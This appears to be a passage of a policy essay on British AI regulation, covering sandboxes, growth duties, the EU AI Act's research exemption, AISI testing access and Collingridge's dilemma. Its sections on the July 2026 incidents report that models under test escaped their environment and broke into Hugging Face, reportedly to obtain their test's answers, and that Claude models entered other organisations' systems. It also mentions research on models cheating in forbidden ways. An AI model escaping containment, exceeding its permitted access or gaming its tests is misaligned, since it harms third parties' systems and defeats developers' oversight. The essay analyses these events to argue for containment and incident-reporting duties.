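Suppose, for illustration, that the approved version detects 95 of every 100 dangerous episodes and gives ten false alarms a day. The plan allows an update if the new version detects at least as many episodes and gives fewer false alarms when tested on data from patients whose records the company did not use for training. The company could therefore send hospitals a version that detects 96 episodes and gives six false alarms without another application. It would have to apply again for a version that detects 92 and gives two, even though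 tired nurses might well prefer having fewer false alarms.

Later the company finds that its model can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. That would be very useful, but the company has to go back to the FDA because the plan didn't cover prediction and doctors would use an advance warning differently from an alarm about current instability.

The main limitation is that the manufacturer has to foresee the change. A manufacturer that trains its own model can describe fairly well how it will retrain the model, but one that builds on another company's language model may not know what the next version will do or when the supplier will withdraw the old one. It would therefore have trouble writing a plan the FDA could approve.

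The FDA developed change plans under its existing powers, but Congress soon wrote them into the statute. The December 2022 amendment made clear that a manufacturer could make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA published its final guidance for AI devices two years later.

### How sandboxes work, and the evidence from British finance

The word "sandbox" covers two arrangements. In an advisory sandbox, the company obeys all the usual rules while the regulator helps it understand them. In the other kind, the regulator or the government also relaxes some of the rules during the trial. The AI Airlock and the ICO's existing sandbox are advisory.

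The FCA's original sandbox, which opened in 2016, has elements of both. A start-up that wanted to test a new payment service, for example, could receive a restricted licence for a few hundred customers, individual guidance on how the rules applied, or a waiver of an FCA rule, though not of an act of Parliament. The start-up agreed in advance how long the test would last, what it would measure and how it would compensate customers if something went wrong.

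The best-known study of the sandbox's effects is *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In it, Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche examined how much money financial technology companies raised before and after they entered the sandbox. They found that entrants raised 15% more capital than companies that did not enter, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

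The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applications for the sandbox's first two groups, selecting for genuine innovation, a benefit to consumers and readiness to test. Investors look for some of the same qualities, so the chosen companies might have raised more money even without the sandbox.

The economists addressed this by comparing each entrant with similar companies that never took part, matched on observable characteristics. Because companies entered in successive groups, they also compared those that had already entered with those that would be accepted later. Since the FCA eventually chose both, a difference between them is less likely to come from its skill at choosing companies that would have succeeded anyway. The result held in both comparisons.

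Comparing companies with later entrants does not fully solve this problem, because a company applies to the sandbox when it is nearly ready to launch, which may also be when it seeks funding. Investors may also have moved money from companies outside the sandbox to those inside. If so, total investment grew by less than the study suggests.

The economists thought the sandbox helped by giving investors better information about the companies and by reducing regulatory costs or uncertainty. That fits the evidence that unclear rules delay products in Europe. But because the study measured money raised, it cannot show whether customers were better off or whether the trials identified dangerous products. It also covered small financial companies before ChatGPT was released, so it is fairly good evidence that sandboxes help start-ups find investors but poor evidence about AI safety.

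### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The British government wants to create sandboxes that can relax acts of Parliament in almost any sector. It announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026. In September, HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027, but by early December ministers appeared not to have introduced the Bill.

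*Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the government's guide for businesses, explains how the sandboxes would work. The government identifies a law that is blocking a new product and legislates to set up a sandbox. Companies apply and agree on the trial's scope and safeguards. They then test the product in the live market while the usual requirement is modified or suspended, and officials can stop the trial if risks emerge. If the evidence shows the change is safe and effective, the government can introduce legislation to make it permanent.

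In an AI Growth Lab, several regulators would test an AI product together. This would address a weakness of regulating by sector, which is that nobody is currently responsible for making sure different regulators give consistent answers. For example, a company that makes an AI assistant for patients with money worries might have to deal with the MHRA, the FCA and the ICO.

Crewless ships make a good case for the powers. Parliament wrote much maritime law long before anyone could build such ships, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *UK to become world's fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up*. Ocean Infinity, a company that operates them, says it has overcome the technological challenges but regulation hasn't moved as quickly. A duty that assumes there is a crew on board protects nobody if the ship has none, and a trial could show what should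 replace it.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, objected in the June debate that successful pilots could lead to law being permanently disapplied. He warned of "a Henry VIII power grab", referring to powers that let ministers change an act of Parliament by statutory instrument. The government's guide confirms that it intends permanent change. Ustaran, Whitehead and Sharif report in *AI Growth Lab* that when ministers consulted on the Lab in late 2025, they asked whether a successful pilot would justify "streamlined powers" to make changes permanent.

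The selection problem in the study of the FCA's sandbox strengthens his objection. Officials would choose the companies, and the companies would know that regulators were watching. If twelve careful companies did no harm in a year without a particular rule, that would not show that twelve thousand unsupervised companies would also do no harm without it.

Trials are also better at measuring benefits than rare harms. Suppose a sandbox suspended rejected job applicants' right to ask for a human review of an automated decision. Within months, employers could show that they were hiring faster. But applicants whom the software had wrongly rejected might never find out, and the evaluation would not count them.

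Parliament could still allow sandboxes while limiting the powers to named requirements, making ministers publish the criteria for success before a trial begins, and having someone independent evaluate the trial. It could also require a full bill to remove any right that protects individuals. The government's guide promises clear safeguards and says that sandboxes will maintain "standards and protections", but it lists no laws that trials can never affect. The text of the Bill should show how seriously to take Lord Clement-Jones's warning.

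In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation.

Since 2019 the ICO has advised selected companies on how to use personal data lawfully in new products. In 2025 it proposed a sandbox of the second kind as well, which would temporarily exempt companies from particular data protection requirements under strict controls and would need a change in the law. The exemptions could help, since data protection law caused most of the delays to AI releases that GovAI identified. But the people whose data a company uses in a trial may not know they are taking part, unlike the customers of a new payment service. Transfers of personal data from the EU also depend on Britain keeping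 its protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, so a generous exemption might cost other businesses more than it saved the ones in the trial.

Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, propose giving this job to a new statutory body, a UK Innovation Office, which would oversee trials in every sector and see through the reforms that follow. They argue that many existing regulators struggle with new kinds of business. A separate office would move faster, but it would know less about medicine or shipping than the regulators whose rules it was relaxing. The government chose to work by sector mainly because of those regulators' knowledge.

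### When a regulator can stop harm without blocking useful products

The three regulators ask for different things when a product changes.

| | FCA: investment assistant | MHRA: drafted radiology report | FDA: intensive-care alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The bank tests it, and the FCA does not approve the model | An approved body assesses it, unless it is in the lowest risk class | The FDA reviews the device and the change plan |
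| When the model changes | The bank tests it again and monitors the results | An approved body assesses any significant change | The company releases it if it passes the agreed tests |
| Main weakness | Customers may suffer before the FCA notices | A useful update may wait for months | The plan may not cover an important change |

The FCA and the FDA avoid blocking updates because their requirements are not tied to one version of the model. A bank has to deliver good outcomes whatever assistant it uses, and the alarm has to detect at least as many emergencies as before. Ordinary device approval, by contrast, applies to one version, so a manufacturer has to repeat at least part of the process when the version changes.

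But a requirement that survives updates protects people only if somebody can tell whether a company has met it. The FDA's test includes a number that a reviewer can check before a hospital receives the update. "Good outcomes" has no number, so the FCA often has to wait for complaints, surveys and the bank's own monitoring. Waiting is reasonable as long as mistakes are reversible. A bank can usually compensate a customer for a bad investment, but a hospital can't undo a missed cardiac arrest. The case for checking before release is therefore stronger when the harm is more serious and permanent.

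The regulator also needs the power to say no. The FDA can refuse a plan, and the FCA can restrict a bank's business, so companies have a reason to take the regulators' advice seriously. But the FCA does not regulate the developers of general-purpose chatbots, so they can decline when it asks them for better disclaimers.

### Growth duties

Since 2017 many British regulators have had a duty to consider economic growth in their decisions. The FCA has had a separate secondary objective, to support growth and international competitiveness, since 2023. The Regulating for Growth Bill would strengthen such duties and give ministers powers to say what growth means for different regulators. According to City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda*, the government wants leading regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, to have a clear mandate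 to prioritise growth. The Health and Safety Executive is one of the 19 regulators that received the AI letter.

Supporters of a growth duty reasonably argue that regulators have a bias toward caution, which the duty is meant to correct. A regulator is blamed when a product it approved hurts someone, but few people notice the patients who would have benefited from a product it delayed.

Smakman and Davies (2024) examined the regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions in *New rules?*, an Ada Lovelace Institute report on lessons from other sectors. The institute is a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. Their case studies drew on interviews, workshops and earlier research. They concluded that secondary objectives for innovation and competitiveness can compromise safety efforts without producing much public benefit.

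The evidence comes from experts' accounts of a few sectors, which don't compare similar regulators with and without a growth duty. It gives little indication of how large the effect is, and it was published before regulators had much experience of generative AI. Still, the three cases suggest that a growth duty is more of a danger where regulators rely on broad outcomes and judgement, as Britain's do. If the regulator has already fixed the minimum, the duty would have little influence on whether an alarm detects 95 emergencies or 92. It could have much more influence on an official deciding whether a bank's testing is good enough, or how long to let a doubtful trial continue.

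The government never monitored how regulators applied the existing duty, so it could not assess the duty's effect, according to the National Audit Office's *DBT and HMT must improve support for regulators to kickstart economic growth*. Nearly three-quarters of the regulators surveyed by the auditors said they had taken specific steps to apply it. Ministers have also told regulators to be less risk-averse without defining how much risk they should accept.

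In *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth* (May 2026), the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee asked for clear guidance on how to weigh growth against the protection of consumers and the environment. It also wanted ministers to give regulators "political cover" when asking them to take more risk. Without that cover, an official who approves a doubtful AI product to please the Treasury will take the blame alone if the product fails.

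Chris Carr, in *The Regulating For Growth Bill* (2026), doubts that a stronger growth duty will change much. Carr sees a reasonably good chance that the Bill will help regulators adapt faster, provided it can actually make sandbox changes permanent quickly, but expects it to make the regulatory system more complex. If the growth duty has no effect, it will not harm safety either. Ministers would do better to state the trade-offs they want, so that regulators could follow them and Parliament could object to them.

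### Money and staff

To judge a bank's tests of an AI assistant, a regulator needs staff who understand how such tests go wrong. These specialists are expensive to hire because AI companies want them too. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators build AI skills and tools. Split equally among the 19 regulators that received the January letters, that would be about £530,000 each, enough for a handful of specialists for a year.

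Regulators that charge the companies they oversee can more easily pay for AI specialists. Financial firms fund the FCA through levies, so it can ask a growing industry for more money. Natural England depends mostly on taxpayers and has to pay for AI specialists from the same budget as everything else.

Regulators' workload is also increasing. In July, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026), a peer pointed out in the Lords that a new cyber security bill would add to the duties of regulators already taking on AI, and asked whether they would have the skills and resources. The minister replied that the bill would let them recover more of their costs through fees, and that the National Cyber Security Centre would advise them. On AI, she mentioned only that the Regulatory Innovation Office helps regulators to use it and to follow developments in their sectors.

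Kingman and Vadera want regulators to cut staff substantially but have more freedom to recruit specialists. The two aims are compatible if AI takes over much of the routine work. The FCA is already building AI tools to help it oversee 60,000 businesses that will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028, and an AI agent to supervise trade reporting by about 9,000 small firms. It will need staff who can tell when the agent has missed something.

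Smaller regulators could share specialists instead of each competing for their own. A team that knows how to test a language model for invented facts could help the MHRA with radiology reports one month and the Legal Services Board with a chatbot for tenants the next. Each regulator would still decide how much error was acceptable in its field.

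## Risks that sector regulators cannot reach

Even a regulator with plenty of AI specialists can act only against the companies it regulates, and those are usually last in the supply chain. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a software company uses it to build an assistant that schedules repairs, and a water company buys the assistant. If the assistant keeps missing leaks, Ofwat can question and fine the water company, but not the software company or the developer.

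Sector regulation may be enough when the harm comes from how a water company uses an AI assistant. But some severe risks arise before there is any product, when the model does not belong to any sector. A thief could steal the model during training, the model could damage other people's computers while the developer is testing it, or the developer's staff could use it for months without releasing it.

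Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk AI product to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine that manufacturers could fit to many kinds of aircraft. A model could also cause harm before anyone builds it into a product, just as an engine can explode on the test stand.

### The test incidents of July 2026

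In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. California later sued OpenAI over the incident. After the disclosure, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

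OpenAI's models got past a barrier that was supposed to contain them. Anthropic's models had internet access they should not have had, because of a misunderstanding between the company and an outside testing partner (Mondaq, 2026). No bank, hospital or other customer was using the models in either case.

Both companies were running cybersecurity tests, which developers use to find out how dangerous a model is. Supporters of frontier-model laws want more of these tests. A developer that skipped them would know less about its model and might release it anyway, so the incidents don't show that the tests are a mistake. But a law that requires dangerous tests should also require developers to contain them.

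### Who had power over the tests in Britain?

No British regulator had clear authority over how OpenAI or Anthropic ran these tests. The tests involved no financial firm for the FCA to question and no medical device for the MHRA to withdraw. If the models had reached British people's personal data, Hugging Face might have had to report the breach to the ICO, but that duty would have fallen on the victim. Breaking into a computer is a crime in Britain, but the offence depends on what a person knew and intended, and nobody at either company appears to have intended a break-in.

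AISI understands the technology best but has no authority to act. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* points out that AISI cannot demand access to a model before or after release.

On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to ask Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The committee published her letter as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

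In May, before the incidents, an MP had asked Narayan a similar question, calling voluntary commitments through AISI insufficient. He replied that many rules already applied to AI at the point of use, and that ministers had new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). Those powers could protect chatbot users, but they would not have applied to a model that nobody outside the company was using.

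In October he promised to look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, using a cyber security bill already before the Lords. He also told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, which is sensible advice, but the July incidents happened without a release. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked. If so, the government might learn about a break-in from the victim, while the developer, which has the test records, would not have to report anything.

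### The AI Act's exemption for research

The EU has a law aimed at developers, the AI Act, but most of its duties apply only once a developer places a model on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, describes this as a structural gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

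There are good reasons for such an exemption. Researchers test many models they never release, and few have the resources to document every experiment as if it were a product. Legislators also had less reason to worry about unreleased models when models could do little except answer questions. The exemption became much riskier once developers began testing agents that can operate computers on their own.

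Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the July incidents. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the Act generally does not apply to internal research models or to testing before release, so incidents in test environments may fall outside it. He does not think the EU's Digital Services Act fills the gap, because that law applies to large platforms and search engines, and an internal model is not part of the service they offer. Andrš (2026), however, argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases publicly.

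A Commission official offered a compromise under which the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official believed had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This would let the Commission investigate an escape, but it is poorly suited to preventing one. A developer would learn that the law applied to its test only after the test had gone wrong, so it could argue that it had no duty to take precautions beforehand.

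The exception for real-world testing might support a stronger case. Once a model operates on another organisation's live systems, it is hard to describe the test as confined to a laboratory. But the companies could reply that the exception is for tests that a developer deliberately runs in the real world, and that they had meant to keep theirs isolated.

The Commission could also rely on the duties that both companies already have because they sell systemic-risk models in the EU. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce risks, including those from the models' development, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) notes. This argument is strongest if one of the models in the tests was already on sale in Europe, because the companies could say that their duties did not cover models they had not yet placed on the market.

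Even a win for the Commission might not settle whether developers must report later incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require developers to report future ones.

### The Commission's inquiries

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect a few days after Anthropic's disclosure. By the end of August, the Commission had sent more than 30 developers requests for information about systemic risk, Huxiu reported.

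In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on 24 November.

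Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had not found that either company broke the law.

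The EU is still better placed than Britain, because it has an office with legal powers to demand documents and staff to read them. But a court may have to decide whether the EU can punish anyone for what the staff find. Legislators could settle the question by amending the exemption. For example, they could keep it for ordinary research but require the developers of systemic-risk models to contain their tests and report any escape.

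### What AISI's voluntary testing achieves

Britain examines models before release mainly through AISI, which has agreements with the major developers for early access. It assesses what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) reports that the government had committed £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade, compared with £10 million for existing regulators. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls AISI the best-funded government agency that focuses on regularly evaluating powerful models.

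In January 2026 the government told the Lords that AISI's findings were leading developers to improve their safeguards, including protections against cyber risks (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)). In June a minister said that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Parallel Parliament. AISI has also published research on models that cheat by pursuing a task in ways the rules forbid, and warned that more capable models may cheat in more damaging ways that are harder to detect. This research is directly relevant to the July incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test.

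Outsiders can't judge how much difference the testing makes. An MP or peer asked in January whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament). This secrecy may help AISI keep developers' trust, but it also means the public may not find out when a developer refuses a test or ignores the results.

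### When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. American organisations had tested it but AISI had not, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Three months earlier, Lord Young had cited Anthropic's cooperation with AISI as evidence that companies would put safety first.

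Anthropic faced no consequences, because it had broken no rule. AISI could not delay the launch, fine the company or demand a copy of the model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He also noted that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 may not have been entirely Anthropic's. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described the request as AISI's second setback within a month. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*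 also attributes the withholding of Mythos 5.1 to the White House, whereas Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

Access has since resumed after the US government reversed its position, and on 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name every model, so it is unclear whether AISI has now tested Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

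Supporters of a statutory AISI can fairly cite this episode as evidence that voluntary access is fragile. But a British statute might not have helped. Parliament could require developers to submit a model before offering it in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 outside the United States. If it had offered the model in Britain, it would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from its own government. A statute would have given it a reason either to resist the request or to keep the model out of Britain.

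### The Joint Committee's case for a law

Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights made the broadest case for regulating development in a report on 14 September 2026. It concluded that British laws apply to AI mainly when someone uses it, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. It also found that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*).

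The committee looked for existing laws that might apply to developers and found gaps in each. The Equality Act covers those who provide services to the public, so it may not reach a developer that sells only to other businesses. The Human Rights Act binds public authorities, but private companies do nearly all AI development. Producers can be liable for defective products even when they are not at fault, but this covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Developers can also use contracts to exclude liability to the companies that use their models. A business harmed by a faulty model might therefore have no claim against the developer.

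According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee proposed a new AI bill that would place duties on every company in the chain, in proportion to its role and the risk. A single oversight body would approve high-risk uses in advance and could order unsafe systems off the market. Separately, developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI, which would become a statutory body. The committee also wanted to ban the development of very powerful systems that might evade effective human control.

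Much of the committee's evidence concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. These problems mostly arise when someone uses AI, and sector regulators can already deal with some of them. The ICO told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The committee makes a more convincing case for a duty to submit new models to AISI than for a new regulator for all of AI, because no existing regulator can do that job.

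### OpenAI and the peers

OpenAI has also called for binding rules in Britain. According to Mondaq, it suggested replacing the sector-specific approach with rules made for AI and giving AISI a central role. Sector regulation places little burden on OpenAI, so the company is not simply seeking relief from it. But OpenAI already submits models to AISI, so a compulsory scheme would add less work for it than for a rival that does not. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that month that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or building barriers against smaller competitors.

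It is reasonable to suspect that regulation would keep out start-ups, but a duty limited to the few companies at the frontier, like the heaviest duties in the American state laws, would not do so.

A Lords debate on 16 June included a call for a statutory power to delay the launch of unsafe models, according to Parallel Parliament. Peers have since proposed amendments to the cyber security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre as a last resort, if it posed a catastrophic risk to national security, critical infrastructure or human life. Such a power is useful only if the minister learns of the danger in time, so it would work better alongside a duty to report incidents.

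The government rejected the amendments. The Cabinet Office said Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

### Would a single regulator duplicate expertise?

In *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary published by the law firm Brabners, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) doubt that one body could regulate AI in every sector. They argue that it might lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services, and could end up applying the same rules to all of them. An AI regulator would, for instance, have to hire people who understand scans to judge the radiology software in the AI Airlock, while the MHRA already has them.

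This is a strong objection to the committee's oversight body, but it hardly applies to a body that examines developers. Checking whether a test environment is secure takes knowledge of computer security and of how AI agents behave, and knowing about hospitals or pensions doesn't help much. AISI is the only British public body that regularly tests frontier models, so making its role statutory would duplicate little. There would be far more duplication if each of the 19 regulators that received the government's letter tried to test the same model for dangerous abilities.

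### Can a British law bind an American developer?

Most frontier developers are American. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Narayan himself has said that much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy and national security comes from outside the country.

Parliament can still set conditions for selling in Britain, as it does for imported cars and medicines. The EU does this through the AI Act, and most of the largest American developers have signed the accompanying code of practice. Britain is a smaller market, so a developer would lose less by leaving, and ministers would have less leverage. Duties that match those in the EU or California would be easier to enforce, because a developer that already does the work has little reason to leave to avoid sending Britain the results.

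That leverage disappears if a company neither sells nor intends to sell the model in Britain. A test in California could damage a British company's computers, and a British regulator might have no practical way to inspect the test or punish the developer. The Cabinet Office is right about this limit, but sector regulators face it too and have even less contact with the developer, so it is no reason to prefer them. The limit does give governments a reason to agree on common rules for testing and to tell each other about incidents.

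### Would compulsory tests delay new models?

Under the Joint Committee's proposal for AISI, a developer would have to submit each new powerful model for testing. The main burden would be a few engineers' time if the developer could still launch on its planned date. But if it needed permission to launch, British users would have to wait whenever AISI was short of staff or had not reached a decision.

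GovAI found that new models rarely reach Britain late, and Britain could lose that prompt access. Ludlam and colleagues also point out that developers keep updating their software after release. A law that required approval for every update would recreate the problem that the FDA's change plans are meant to solve.

Parliament could reduce the delay by giving AISI a fixed period, such as three weeks, after which the developer could launch unless a minister objected on published grounds. It could also limit the duty to new models and to updates that add significant abilities. AISI might sometimes need longer than three weeks to find a hidden danger, so this would protect the public less than an approval system would. It would still give AISI more than it can insist on now.

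A test just before launch would not have prevented the July incidents, because it comes too late to make the developer's own earlier tests safe. To do that, the law would have to cover security during development and internal use. Such a duty need not delay a launch, although a developer might have to spend more on test environments and postpone some tests until those environments were ready.

### A narrow law alongside sector rules

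Two proposals from 2024 tried to combine the approaches. That September, the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, brought together people from industry, universities and campaign groups to write a paper. They wanted to keep sector regulation and give the regulators much more money, expertise and power. They also proposed a narrow bill that would place binding duties on well-resourced developers of highly capable models, building on the promises those developers had made in Seoul. Officials and expert bodies would set most of the technical details.

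The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, had taken a similar position in February. In *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson supported the government's sector-specific approach for most uses of AI. But they argued that existing regulators would struggle to "reach" the developers of general-purpose models, and that this could put an undue burden on smaller companies. A regulator that can't make a developer fix a fault has to demand more from the small firm that built a product on the model. This is an argument for a frontier-model law on grounds of innovation as well as safety.

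Whittlestone and colleagues wanted AISI's access to models written into law as soon as possible. They warned that voluntary agreements could break down over time and make the government too deferential to the industry. AISI did lose access in September 2026, although this was reportedly due more to pressure from the American government than to reluctant companies. Whittlestone was advising DSIT one day a week when the piece came out, so its praise for the government's direction is not wholly independent.

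The Tony Blair Institute agreed that AISI should become a statutory body but insisted that it should not become a regulator. Developers share information with AISI partly because it cannot punish them, and the institute thought enforcement powers would threaten AISI's position as a trusted technical body. The Joint Committee's plan avoids part of this problem by giving a separate body the power to impose penalties, but developers might still become more guarded if they knew AISI's findings could lead to a fine. That risk is probably worth accepting for the most serious dangers, since a test has limited value if nobody can act on the result.

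A combined system would largely answer the objection about duplication, because the MHRA would still decide whether a diagnostic tool was safe for patients and the new law would cover only the AI model's developer. It would partly answer the objection about innovation, because small companies would be exempt. It could not give Britain control over models that developers build and keep abroad.

The 2024 proposals need updating in one respect, because a law modelled on the Tony Blair Institute's paper could have the same gap as the AI Act. The institute judged that frontier models posed only limited cyber risks at the time, and its paper concentrated on evaluating models and monitoring them after release. The American state laws come somewhat closer to covering the gap, since they require large developers to report to the state on the risks of using their models internally. Huxiu notes that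 developing a model can also bring a company under the Illinois law, although the main disclosure duties in these laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

The narrow law could also make the sector regulators more effective. The Tony Blair Institute proposed letting AISI share relevant findings with them while protecting trade secrets. If AISI discovered that a model tends to ignore instructions during long tasks, it could warn Ofwat. Ofwat could then ask the water company whether its repair assistant used that model and who was checking the schedule.

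## Legislating early or waiting

People who agree that a narrow law for frontier developers would be useful may still disagree about when to pass it. Parliament may legislate against the wrong danger if it acts now, but if it waits until the danger is clear, millions of people may already depend on the technology that causes it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem of when to regulate new technologies in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, a government can change it easily but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, people have come to rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of cars, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution.

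Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." His dilemma differs from the pacing problem, in which law lags behind technology, because passing laws faster wouldn't help legislators foresee which laws are needed. In 1908, a legislature that could pass a law in an afternoon still wouldn't have known what to do about cars. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), which quotes Collingridge's line, treats the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem.

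How a developer releases a frontier model partly determines how hard the model is to change later. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it within hours, with some disruption to customers who have built products on it. The company cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

Early ignorance of a technology's effects, the first half of the dilemma, is less complete for AI models than it was for cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that these effects usually become evident only once people use the technology widely. But a developer can test an unreleased model for some dangerous abilities, so part of a government's ignorance comes from not having the results.

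Collingridge proposed ways to manage his dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, including these remedies. He advised governments to keep several options open, to avoid depending on any one technology and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, a good early law would be easy to reverse and would produce the missing knowledge. A duty to report serious incidents fits this description fairly well, unlike a law that forces every developer to adopt one particular safeguard.

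### Waiting for information

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a similar trade-off mathematically. Each sector of the model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

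Their results assume that the damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's abilities. They also assume that society learns about the risk as time passes without a disaster, and learns no faster if more sectors use the technology. Finally, they assume that the planner who decides for society cares only about average gains and losses. Under these assumptions, a sector should switch to the technology once the extra output outweighs the chance of a disaster in the near future, multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back and by the size of the loss.

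In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After t years without a disaster, the odds that one is coming are:

0.25 × e^(−t/20)

One year without damage lowers the probability only from 20% to about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%. Because the evidence builds up slowly and the damage could be permanent, the ideal pace of adoption is slow. The new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

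Faster growth in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, but only when the potential damage would exceed the technology's benefits. The potential damage grows as fast as the technology does, and when output is growing quickly, a short delay sacrifices little compared with the output still to come. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

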